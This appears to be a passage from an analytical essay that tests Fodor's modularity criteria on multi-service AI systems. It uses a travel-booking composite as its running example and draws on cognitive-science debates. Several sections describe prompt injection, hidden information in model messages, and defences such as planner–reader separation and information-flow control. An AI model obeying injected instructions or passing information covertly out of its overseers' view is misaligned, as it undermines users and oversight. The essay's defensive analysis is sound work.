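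Services that share a base model should show the same pattern. Travel companies that rent a better model will tend to get both better translations and better hotel searches. That would be evidence of a common part, but the services could still run separately and have no access to one another's information.

### Pietraszewski and Wertz, and Egeland's reply

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the whole debate rests on a confusion. They distinguish three levels of describing a mind. The intentional level describes a person who sees, believes and wants things, the functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes neurons and chemicals. They compare this to describing vanilla ice cream by its taste, by the structure of the vanillin molecule, or by the physics of its particles.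 All three descriptions are correct, and they don't compete.

On their reading, Fodor works at the intentional level, and his modules are the parts of the mind that a central "you" cannot reach. Evolutionary psychologists work at the functional level, where there is no central "you" and no place where all the information comes together. Every mechanism at this level is trivially encapsulated, because it takes only certain inputs. Asking whether a mechanism has access to everything in the mind would be like asking whether gas exchange in the lungs has access to every other bodily process.

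Fodor himself refused to call every separate functional part a module. Pietraszewski and Wertz quote him as saying it is a tautology that such parts exchange information only through their inputs and outputs. He complained that other people's confusion on this point had embarrassed cognitive science for decades.

They are right that the word has caused a lot of misunderstanding, but encapsulation doesn't need a central "you". The equation f(x, s, w) = f(x, s, ∅) has terms only for a request (x), a store (s) and everything held elsewhere (w). A tester can change the orchestrator's notes and measure the effect on a translation without assuming that the composite has a central self. Encapsulation is trivial only if everything a mechanism draws on counts as its input, which the rule about inputs forbids.

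They mainly reject the idea that encapsulation is an intrinsic property, one that a mechanism has by itself and not in relation to particular information. Barrett and Kurzban similarly say that a mechanism can be encapsulated from some types of information but not others. This correction is useful because "the translation service is encapsulated" is a vague claim until someone specifies what information the service is encapsulated from. Still, an engineer can build a shared memory that holds everything the services produce, so a composite may well have a place where all the information comes together.

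Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that the two sides often do mean the same thing by "module". Many critics and defenders of massive modularity understand a module mainly as a domain-specific mechanism, and domain specificity makes sense at the functional level. He cites, among others, Barrett and Kurzban, who hold that specialisation always brings domain specificity. Egeland also mentions another reading of Fodor, as doubting that functional descriptions could ever fully explain thought.

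Pietraszewski and Wertz had called massive modularity "boringly axiomatic", a mere consequence of natural selection. Egeland answers this by showing what a real consequence of the theory looks like. In its simplest form, the Price equation says that selection changes the average value of a trait, z̄, by

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ)/w̄,

where wᵢ is the fitness of organism i, zᵢ is its value of the trait, and w̄ is the average fitness. If taller animals leave more offspring, for instance, the covariance is positive and average height rises. With a few further assumptions, one can derive when it pays to help relatives. But one can't derive that the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms, which is something researchers have to find out by observation.

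Egeland has the stronger argument on this point. It may be almost trivially true that every mechanism has a function, but it doesn't follow that every mechanism has a narrow domain. He advises researchers to say which of Fodor's properties they mean by "modular" and to derive predictions from them, such as whether scores on different tasks should correlate. The same advice would help people who describe AI systems as modular.

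### How many AI services count as modules

If a module is any specialised mechanism, nearly every AI service is one. The translation, search and payment services each have a function, and the orchestrator's function is to coordinate them. Even a general chatbot accepts only certain forms of input, so it has a domain in Barrett and Kurzban's sense. This would not trouble them, because they consider it unhelpful to ask whether a system is modular and would rather ask how it processes information.

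Carruthers's two remaining requirements exclude somewhat more services, but not always the right ones. A translation service that returns its drafts along with the result fails because its inner steps are accessible, even though results from testing it in isolation may well carry over to the full system. A service that reads all the orchestrator's notes can pass, as long as it can fail separately and its inner workings are hidden, but its isolated test results probably won't carry over.

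Fodor's requirement excludes far more. The payment service may pass if it uses only the amount, the currency, the card reference and its own records. The translation service passes only if the developer denies it access to the notes and any shared memory. The orchestrator can hardly pass while doing its job. Services that remember users, search shared documents or call one another for information mid-task will often fail too, so few of the more capable ones are likely to qualify.

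A tester who learns that a service is a module gains −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the fraction of services that count as modules. If 98 of 100 services met the loose definition and 10 met the strict one, the loose label would provide about 0.03 bits and the strict label about 3.3 bits.

The loose definition is useful in biology, where researchers often don't know what a mechanism is for, and asking about its function can lead them to look for specialisation they would otherwise have missed. A developer usually knows what a service is for, having built it. A tester needs to find out which outside information can change the service's answers, but a company can truthfully call its services modular in the loose sense even if they all read the same memory.

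## Which criteria natural-language interfaces violate

The orchestrator in the travel composite can send the translation service a paragraph of Portuguese and add a sentence of its own, such as "The guest is hoping she can cancel." The service can use that sentence and still be encapsulated, because the sentence is part of the request. Under Fodor's definition, a text interface therefore doesn't breach encapsulation, whatever the text contains. This is puzzling, because encapsulation should have kept the guest's hopes out of the translation.

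In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers defends the distinction behind this result. Critics had objected that the language faculty can't be a module because it receives input from so many others. He answers that a module can accept a wide range of inputs, but is limited in what other information it can consult while it works. For example, his simple module for practical reasoning accepts any belief or desire as input but can consult very little else.

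Fodor expects modules to be encapsulated mainly because that keeps their computation tractable, but a system would have just as much to compute if all of a person's beliefs arrived as input. His argument therefore requires a limit on input as well, and a tester needs one for much the same reason.

### What a system can fetch and what it can use

Fodor describes encapsulation in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is that a system can't access information held elsewhere. The other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from his 1983 book, is that the data that can bear on a perceptual hypothesis are "considerably less than the organism may know".

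For human vision, the two descriptions go together. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the visual system can't access the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal, and it can't use that knowledge even when it is part of the visual input. Suppose she measures the lines and writes "these lines are equal" next to them. The lines still look unequal when she sees the note, because the process that judges their length can't use the meaning of a sentence.

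A service built on a general language model cannot look up the orchestrator's information for itself, but the orchestrator can include any belief, goal or argument it holds in a request, and the model may use it. By Fodor's second description, such a service is hardly encapsulated at all.

The influence is easy to locate with a little probability. Let d be the document to translate and C the orchestrator's store. If the orchestrator writes the request and the service is encapsulated, the probability of a translation y is

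P(y | d, s, C) = Σ P(x | d, C) · P(y | x, s),

where the sum runs over every request x that the orchestrator might write. Encapsulation keeps C out of the last factor. It has no effect on the factor before it, which covers how the orchestrator words the request.

The fixed-request test measures only the last factor, so the service can pass while the user's hopes are changing its translations. To measure both factors, a tester can hold the document fixed, change the notes, and let the orchestrator write a new request each time. Suppose that, on 1,000 cancellation clauses, the fixed-request test shows no excess over noise but the new test shows an excess of 9 percentage points. The notes must then be affecting the translations through the wording of the requests.

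Short notes from a memory system often led GPT-5.2 to adopt a user's mistaken moral view, and an orchestrator could put the same words into a request.

Free text causes this problem only when the model behind it is general enough to use the text's content. The narrowly trained translation systems of 2019 would have just translated "The guest is hoping she can cancel."

### How much a message can carry

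Information theory puts an upper limit on what a caller can pass on in one request. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible messages of n tokens, and each can carry at most n log₂ V bits. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is

1,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16,600 bits.

An orchestrator that could send only one of twenty labels would be limited to

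log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

Real text carries much less than the maximum because it is partly predictable. The average information in a message X of n tokens is

H(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) ≤ n log₂ V,

where each term is the uncertainty about the next token for someone who has read the text so far. The two sides are equal only if every token is equally likely at every point, which would produce gibberish. If "much" follows "thank you very" 95% of the time, it adds only about 0.07 bits when it appears. A word with one chance in a thousand adds about 10.

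Suppose an orchestrator's messages average 3 bits per token. A 1,000-token message then carries 3,000 bits, still about 700 times as much as one of the twenty labels. The tester could try each label a hundred times in a morning. There would be roughly 2³⁰⁰⁰ typical messages, a number with about 900 digits. Many of them would mean the same to a person, but the tester can't treat those as one request, since a model may respond differently to two wordings of the same thing.

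A narrow channel can still let any particular fact through. Two of the twenty labels would be enough to convey whether the user wants to cancel. The advantage of a narrow channel is that the tester can find out in advance what the service does with every label.

These numbers also affect one of Drexler's proposed controls, constraining a system by restricting the information that crosses its boundary. A text interface limits the amount of information per message but hardly limits the subject. A thousand tokens can describe the user's health, budget and reasons for travelling in addition to carrying the Portuguese text.

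### Content and instructions in one channel

A language-model service receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, so text that it should only process can change what it does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, ranks it as the most important attack on applications built on language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explains that databases once had a problem that looks similar to prompt injection. Websites combined their own commands with text from visitors, and if part of a visitor's text was mistaken for a command, the visitor could read or change everything in the database.

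Parameterised queries reliably prevent injection attacks on databases. The program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. After a decade of data leaks, better defaults made these attacks rare on websites.

Language models don't process instructions and data in different ways. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark which part of the text is data, or train a model to give priority to its instructions, and both make prompt injection harder. But David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve it. The NCSC post therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do.

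The human parser doesn't have this weakness. A person who hears "Stop understanding English" understands it, and her parser handles the next sentence as usual. The parser analyses a command like any other sentence. The central systems determine whether she obeys it, and they can take into account who is speaking and why.

A translation service built on a general model can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to translate, as users of Google Translate found. The hotel terms in the travel composite contain many ordinary instructions, such as "contact reception before noon", which the service has to translate without following.

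### The translation service, mark by mark

The table below applies Fodor's nine marks to the translation service, assuming the service uses a general model and exchanges free text with the orchestrator. The verdicts are inferences from his definitions, because he was not writing about software.

| Mark | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Fails | It accepts text about anything, and the text can change which question it answers |
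| Mandatory operation | Fails | It can refuse, ask a question or do a different job, depending on what the caller writes |
| Limited central access | Depends on design | The developer can return its reasoning to the orchestrator or withhold it |
| Speed | Depends on design | A limit on reasoning steps keeps it quick, but without one it may reason at length |
| Informational encapsulation | Can hold, but does little | It can have a separate store, but the caller can send it anything in words |
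| Shallow output | Fails | It can return an explanation, an argument or a plan as easily as a translation |
| Fixed neural architecture | Can survive | It can run on a model of its own, and exchanging text doesn't merge two models |
| Characteristic breakdown | Can survive | The operator can shut it down while search and payment keep running |
| Characteristic development | Unaffected | The interface has no bearing on how the service acquired its abilities |

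Natural-language interfaces violate Fodor's criterion of mandatory operation, which requires a module to do its job regardless of the wider system's goals. An orchestrator can write "translate this only if the terms allow cancellation", and a capable service will comply. The wider system's goals then determine whether the service translates the text. This is true even though an encapsulated service consults nothing outside the request and, noise aside, always responds to the same request in the same way.

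Failing the shallow-output criterion matters most for whatever reads the translation. The orchestrator is usually a general model too, so it also receives content and instructions in a single channel and has the same difficulty telling them apart. A mistake that begins in a hotel's terms can therefore spread beyond the service that first read them.

A developer could meet the other criteria by hiding the service's reasoning, limiting its steps, giving it a separate store and running it on its own model. With selective breakdown, the service would then meet five of the nine criteria, including the one Fodor weights most heavily, and would arguably qualify as a module. It still wouldn't be separable in any useful sense, because a tester could try only a tiny fraction of the requests the orchestrator might send.

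Fodor had little reason to separate encapsulation from domain specificity, since his standard examples, such as face recognition and sentence parsing, have both. A text interface can remove a service's domain specificity while leaving it encapsulated, but a tester needs both properties.

### Language as a link between human modules

Some psychologists and philosophers have proposed that human modules also communicate in natural language. Carruthers, in *Thinking in language?*, suggests that language might serve as a "lingua franca" between partly modular central systems. If so, language would help turn a collection of specialised systems into a flexible mind.

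Duval's *In defense of language-independent flexibility* (2024) describes how Carruthers's 2002 proposal works. Suppose one system represents a wall as the shortest in the room, and another represents the same wall as red. Neither can form the thought that the shortest wall is red. But both send their output to the language faculty, which can build the sentence "The shortest wall is red". When the person says this silently to herself, the part of the faculty that understands speech converts it into a format that many other systems can use.

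Carruthers restricts the claim to one place in the mind, between the modules that form beliefs and desires and the system that decides what to do. Critics had pointed out that vision combines shape and location without language. Carruthers agrees, and says his proposal was never about vision.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on disoriented people. *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson, 1999) built on Cheng's finding that disoriented rats rely on the shape of a chamber and ignore other cues. In a rectangular room, shape alone narrows the search for food to two diagonally opposite corners, because both have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right.

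Hermer and Spelke had tried a similar task with children aged 18 to 24 months. A child watched someone hide an object in a corner, then a parent covered the child's eyes and turned the child around slowly. One wall was blue, which was enough to distinguish the two corners. The children still searched both equally often, whereas adults went straight to the correct one.

Children begin to succeed at about six, around the age when many of them start using the words "left" and "right" to describe the room. In a study of five- to seven-year-olds, children who produced phrases such as "left of the orange one" were more likely to succeed. Success was not related to age, nonverbal intelligence or vocabulary size. This is a correlation, and both abilities might depend on something else that matures at the same time.

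Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues tested the role of language more directly by giving adults a second task to occupy their language faculty. Sixteen students stood in a felt-walled room of about 1.9 by 1.2 metres with one blue wall. They watched the experimenter hide a ring of keys in a corner, then closed their eyes and turned around at least ten times. Throughout, they shadowed speech, repeating aloud a recording of political articles from a newspaper.

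While shadowing, the students searched like the rats and the young children, choosing the two corners that matched the room's shape without favouring the correct one. Without shadowing, they used the blue wall and were usually right. They always did the shadowing trials first, so practice might have helped them later, but the researchers had found no such effect in an earlier study that varied the order.

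A second experiment tested whether the extra task had been too distracting. People shadowed a clapped rhythm instead of speech, and they found the object about as well as people with no extra task. The researchers had checked that the rhythm was at least as demanding as the speech by having people shadow each while searching a screen for a letter, but with only five people in each group, this check could easily have missed a moderate difference.

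Further experiments showed that people shadowing speech still noticed and remembered the colour of the wall. They had both pieces of information but failed to combine them. The researchers suggest that two properties of language might explain this. Its vocabulary covers many subjects, and its grammar can combine words from any of them, as in "left of the red truck".

### Doubts about the shadowing experiments

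Later studies have weakened this evidence considerably. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, obtained the original result only when people weren't told explicitly what to do. The students in the 1999 study had been told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. The effect also disappeared in a larger room. A spatial task interfered with the use of the coloured wall at least as much as speech shadowing did, which is hard to explain if language combines the information.

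*Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* likewise reports that shadowing impaired performance only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information. Repeating meaningless syllables had similar effects to repeating meaningful prose. If people used sentences to combine information, one might expect prose to interfere more, though producing any speech may occupy part of the language faculty.

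In *Massive Modularity, Content Integration, and Language*, the philosopher Collin Rice (2011) raises the more basic objection that Carruthers's data support neither of two possible readings of his thesis.

Duval makes the strongest case against the argument by returning to rodents. Their brains contain place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. After the animal is disoriented, the places where these cells fire usually realign with the shape of the enclosure. They can also realign with a coloured card on the wall if the animal has already watched the card stay in place for a few minutes while oriented.

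A mouse can't work out where it is from the card alone. If the card is about 15 centimetres away, the mouse could be anywhere on a rough half-circle around it. Duval argues that the mouse's brain must combine the card with the shape of the enclosure to settle on one place. Mice have no language, so at least some animals can combine the two kinds of information without it. Humans also have place cells, and probably inherited the same arrangement.

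In Duval's view, the rats in the original experiments ignored the other cues because they were disoriented before each visit and never learned that those cues were stable. One study of rats seems to conflict with this explanation, though he thinks its results are too odd to interpret with confidence. He acknowledges that his argument assumes separate systems for shape and for other features, which some researchers deny. Since both systems give information about the animal's location, combining them is a smaller achievement than combining, say, a wall's colour with its price.

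Carruthers had given up the argument by 2012. On his later account, adults notice that "it is left of the red wall" contains everything they need, repeat it to themselves while they are being turned, and then treat it somewhat like an instruction. This account explains why speech shadowing interferes, since shadowing stops them from repeating the sentence, but it doesn't require language to be the only thing that can join two modules.

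The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who took part in the original experiments, still thinks language has a larger role. In *Precis of What Babies Know* (2024), she suggests that words represent things more economically than the mind's early specialised systems do, which lets ideas from different systems combine. Young infants seem to see a person's movement either as directed at an object or as social, but not as both. At around ten months they begin to understand acts that are both, such as offering someone a toy. Spelke suspects that learning phrases such as "Look, a duck" helps them do this, but calls the question open.

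Doubts about whether human minds use language to combine information from different domains don't carry over to AI services, because engineers can observe what a text interface does. Grammar lets a writer combine facts from any domains, and a general model can act on the result. For example, an orchestrator might write "her ankle is in plaster, so check for a lift" to the hotel search. This message combines a medical fact with a fact about buildings, which a form with fields only for dates and prices couldn't do.

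Even in Carruthers's original proposal, human modules remain modules because they receive the combined sentence as input. A text interface doesn't breach encapsulation for the same reason. But a geometry module could presumably use only the part of "left of the red wall" that concerns position, whereas a general model can use the whole sentence. So if language did join human modules, each would probably still be narrower than a language-model service that receives the same words.

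### What text has in its favour

An engineer can read the orchestrator's request to the translation service. If she finds "the guest is hoping she can cancel" in it, she can change the orchestrator's instructions so that it stops adding such remarks. David C's advice for detecting attacks includes logging enough information to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of a model's inputs and outputs. Such logs are much easier to interpret when they are in English.

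With readable logs, encapsulation also makes a service's mistakes much easier to investigate, even though it can't guarantee in advance how the service will treat every request. If the translation service is encapsulated, its behaviour depends only on the request and its own store. An engineer who has both can reproduce a failure by sending the logged request to the service alone, repeating the run a few times to allow for noise. If the service had also read the orchestrator's notes, she would need a copy of them as they stood at that moment.

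The tester can also use logged requests from the composite, which are a better sample than any she would invent. With enough of them, she can estimate how often the service fails on requests of that kind. The estimate will hold until the orchestrator starts to word its requests differently, which may happen as soon as someone updates it.

Two services could also pass on far more information by sharing their activations directly than by exchanging text. For each token, a model computes thousands of activations but outputs only one item from its vocabulary. If the services shared activations, their developer would lose the readable record.

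A person can read a message without noticing everything in it. Nobody could see the preference for cats in the number lists used for subliminal learning, and ordinary requests can also contain information that readers miss. If an orchestrator writes "please check this clause carefully" only when the user wants to cancel, the phrase reveals that wish, and few engineers would think to remove it.

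## Interfaces narrower and wider than natural language

With a text interface, the orchestrator can put any information it has into a request, so the translation service no longer meets several of Fodor's criteria. A developer can replace free text with a narrower interface, such as a form with fixed fields or a specialised programming language, or with a wider one that lets one model read another's internal state.

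### A compiler that contains only its own rules

A programmer can use the database language SQL to search for flats or students by defining what they are. The SQL compiler, which turns a query into steps for the machine, has rules only for general operations such as sorting and filtering rows.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* proposes that people's understanding of other minds works like such a compiler. An earlier computer model of a student choosing among food trucks predicted people's judgements well, but its code mixed rules about belief with rules about brick walls and parking spaces. In the version written in memo, the paper's specialised language, ordinary Python code supplies the map and the walls, and memo's compiler supplies the rules for rational choice and for updating beliefs. The compiler contains nothing about trucks or walls, and every memo program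 uses it unchanged.

The paper calls this wide-scope encapsulation, because a programmer can have the system use any small selection of outside facts. On its own, the compiler seems to meet Fodor's stricter standard. The program and its facts are the request, x, the compiler's rules are the store, s, and nothing else affects the result. However, a memo program can call Python functions while it runs. A function that only does arithmetic on its inputs is harmless, but one that looks up today's train times makes the result depend on information held elsewhere.

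The compiler also restricts which programs it accepts. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he is in. A careless programmer might write that she picks the bar where Ali is, which would require her to know his location. Memo rejects that program with an error message. A general language for probability models runs a similar program and gives a nearly 100% chance that they meet.

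Two systems can work together without sharing their contents. In one example, a figure jumps towards a target while a screen hides the space beneath the jump, and an observer has to judge whether there is a wall there. A program called memo handles the figure's choice, and a separate physics simulator handles its movement. A connecting function sends the simulator the angle and force of the jump and whether there is a wall. It returns one number to memo, which is 1 if the figure reaches the target or 0 if it doesn't, minus the effort. Memo infers that there is probably a wall, since the jump would otherwise waste effort. The teams that built the two programs had never communicated, but somebody still had to realise that physics mattered and write the function.

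### Who supplies the facts

In the paper's prototype, a large language model, DeepSeek v4, receives a problem in words, decides which facts are relevant and writes the program. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. The question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine.

The model listed nine campuses and rated driving, taking the train and flying to each. For Irvine, the ratings were 4, 2 and −2. Memo then worked out what the ticket implies. If each campus is equally likely at first, the calculation is

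P(Irvine | plane) = P(plane | Irvine) / Σ P(plane | campus),

where the probability of each way of travelling is proportional to the exponential of its rating (taking the program's noise setting as 1). The probability of Irvine falls from 11% to about 0.06%. But if the language model had mistakenly rated flying to Irvine at 4, the answer would have stayed at about 11%. The compiler would have followed its rules correctly in both cases, because it has no way to check the ratings.

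By Fodor's definition, the language model in this arrangement looks very much like a central system. Anything it learned in training could affect which facts it selects. It also controls whether the specialised system runs at all. Asked whether Dartmouth or Yale is the quicker drive from Boston, it wrote ordinary Python instead of using memo. The prototype therefore gives no reason to think that a mind could do without an open system. It does make testing easier, since a tester can check the compiler alone and read the table of ratings for mistakes.

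### Planning without reading

Some recent AI systems similarly use one model to plan and another to read. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), as Girrens and Wang (2026) describe it in *SPA*, the planning model turns the user's request into a program. A second model reads outside text, such as emails and web pages, but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. The planning model never sees the values the program produces.

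FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, shows the path of the data clearly. Suppose a user wants a summary of her three latest emails sent to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the email tool.
2. The software stores the text of the emails in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner has a separate model, which has no tools, summarise the contents. The software stores the summary in another variable.
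4. The planner tells the messaging tool to send that variable.
5. The software checks that the rules allow this, replaces the name with the summary, and sends it.

The planner has organised the whole job without reading the emails. This is possible because the same steps are correct whatever the emails contain, a property that Costa and colleagues call data independence. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

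⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅.

Creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request is not data independent, because the right action depends on what is in the inbox. For such tasks, the planner receives one bit from the reading model, a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the reading model extracts the details into a variable whose contents reach the calendar tool but not the planner.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, has the planner write the complete plan before any tool runs. The planner writes in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, using the reading model, showing something to the user, branching and repeating. A checker traces every value through the plan, and an interpreter then carries out the plan exactly as written. Branches let the system respond to information that the planner foresaw. For example, a travel plan could book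 a hotel only if its terms allow cancellation.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reading model return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. That gives 121 possible results, or about 6.9 bits. Their calendar agent receives a list of time slots. Their bug-fixing agent receives a category of bug and the files and line numbers to look at, but never the bug report itself.

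| System | Tasks | Completed without the restriction | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Costa and colleagues | Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Costa and colleagues | Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Costa and colleagues | Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| Girrens and Wang | All four kinds above | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
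| Jacob and colleagues | Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% |

These figures measure different restrictions. Costa and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare an ordinary planner with a version of FIDES that lacks the yes-or-no answers. Some of the loss came from the model's trouble with variables, since switching to the reasoning model o1 raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

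In Girrens and Wang's comparison, the planner receives no tool results in either column. The difference comes from rules about which tools may receive outside data, which stopped about 53% of the runs. In a version where tasks continued over several requests, letting later planners read stored results raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Restricting where values could go therefore reduced completion far more than hiding stored results did. These tests used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so a stronger one might complete more.

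For shopping and calendars, a few numbers or time slots were apparently enough for the planner. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss in bug fixing to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They had already tried to recover some of that context by having a planner write three repair plans and a model that had seen the report pick the best. The choice passes on at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. *Twin Agent* (2026) likewise argues that planning everything first works poorly for software engineering, because agents must keep inspecting results and revising their strategy.

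A planner can do better if it chooses its questions as it goes. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace outside content on a web page with labelled boxes. The planner can ask a reading model any question about a box, as long as it specifies the type of answer, such as a date or a whole number. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three models did about as well as with the full page, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On the software platform GitLab, however, the planner couldn't find out which new feature somebody had requested until the researchers allowed text answers that a user had approved.

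Fodor's argument about central systems would predict this pattern. The planner becomes encapsulated from the documents, so it does worse on tasks where something unexpected in a document should change the plan. Such an orchestrator could book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon without reading the user's email, but it would learn that the conference had moved across town only if its plan included having the reading model check.

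### The translation service with a form

Most of these designs restrict what the reading model sends back but let the planner send it any text. That protects the planner but doesn't make the reading model easier to test. To make the translation service separable, a developer has to narrow the request as well.

Suppose the travel composite's software copies the hotel's cancellation paragraph straight into the request, and the orchestrator cannot reword it or add a remark. The service returns three fields. The first says whether the refund is full, partial, unavailable, up to the hotel or unclear. The second gives the deadline as 0 to 365 days before arrival, and the third gives the fee as a whole percentage. The number of possible outputs is

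5 × 366 × 101 = 184,830,

or about 17.5 bits, roughly the most that a single token of text can carry.

With free text, the orchestrator's notes, C, could affect the translation through the wording of the request. Now the paragraph, d, completely determines the request. If the service is encapsulated, then

P(y | d, s, C) = P(y | d, s),

and the user's hopes about cancelling cannot change the answer for a given paragraph. Encapsulation now gives the tester the protection that it failed to give with free text.

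The service also regains mandatory operation, because the orchestrator can no longer instruct it to translate only under certain conditions. If it can't interpret a clause, it must return "unclear" instead of refusing or sending back a question. Its output is shallow, and the form has no field for passing its reasoning to the orchestrator.

Domain specificity only partly returns. The orchestrator can't change the question, but the hotel's paragraph is still free text, and a general model might follow an instruction in it. The answer would then still have to fit the three fields but, as Nikolić and colleagues point out, an answer can have the right type and still be incorrect.

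If the developer also limits the service's reasoning steps and runs it on its own model, the service could have eight of Fodor's nine marks to an appreciable degree, compared with five for the text version. The interface does not affect the ninth, characteristic development.

A service limited to this form no longer translates. It can't give the user the hotel's description of its breakfast room, or explain that guests with a medical certificate get their money back. The developer could add a field for certificates, but would have to anticipate every other exception too. The orchestrator can't supply context either, so if the paragraph has one rule for conference guests and another for everyone else, the form needs a field for the type of guest. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on the fields for their bug-fixing agent.

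Their design suggests a partial remedy. The service could also write a full translation and store it in a variable that the user can read but the orchestrator can't. The user would then see that the hotel's lift is out of order until May. The orchestrator, which has the information about her ankle, would still book the third-floor room unless she told it about the lift.

### Handing over the internal state

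Other researchers have tried to give services more information than text can carry. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which are used in attention when the model processes later tokens. The model stores these vectors in its KV cache to avoid recomputing them. A second model normally receives only the text that the first one writes, but a developer can give it the cache instead.

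As *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes, the software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions at every layer and renumbers the positions to form one sequence. The receiver then writes its answer as usual. According to *KVMARK* (2026), with LatentMAS (2025), which transfers the full cache, the receiver continues as if it had computed the sender's cache itself.

One advantage of transferring caches is speed, because the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to read it. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that transferring caches between certain models of different sizes let the receiver produce its first token up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

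Sharing caches can also improve answers. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested receivers that had not seen the sender's input. Its method did better than both text and an earlier way of sharing caches in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair, all with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In another test, a receiver that combined the caches of two models that had each read different documents answered more accurately than a receiver that had all the documents itself.

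These are still research systems. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) notes that agents in every deployed system of this kind communicate in text. Most methods also need closely related models, although *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) translates caches between models that divide text into tokens differently.

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, compares about 15 bits for a token with more than 40,000 for a hidden state. A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for one token. The second figure measures raw storage, much of which may be redundant. A hidden state can preserve information that a written message would leave out, such as the alternatives the sending model considered and the probability it assigned to each, but it can't add information that the model never had.

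Passing a cache also makes encapsulation harder to test. A cache sent with the request counts as part of x, so the receiver can still be encapsulated by definition. But a full cache contains a processed version of everything the orchestrator has read, including its notes, its plan and the conversation with the user. The fixed-request test no longer works, because changing the notes changes the cache and so changes the request. If the notes mention a job interview, the translation service may receive that information even though the orchestrator would never have put it in a message.

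Sending less of the cache may not help. *KVMARK* mentions a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions, selected by attention. A developer could instead remove the positions where the word "interview" appears. But the model will already have used that word to compute the vectors for later positions, so some trace of it may remain in them.

Exchanging caches violates limited central access more directly. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* says of caches and activations that "neither is an output", and a receiver gets these intermediate results from every layer. The composite's other services then have more access to the orchestrator's inner steps, while the people overseeing it have less because they lose the written message. Liu therefore recommends natural language wherever people need to oversee the exchange or the services belong to different organisations.

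Services also become harder to change independently, because their internal data are now the interface. Retraining the orchestrator may change what its vectors mean, and the translation service could then misread them. Some methods train an adapter for each pair of models, so ten models could need 90 adapters if each direction requires its own.

When both services run on the same base model, the boundary between them is hard to locate. The orchestrator reads the conversation and stops, and the translation service continues from the same internal state with different instructions. The computation is almost the same as if the orchestrator had moved on to its next task, though a developer may list them as two services.
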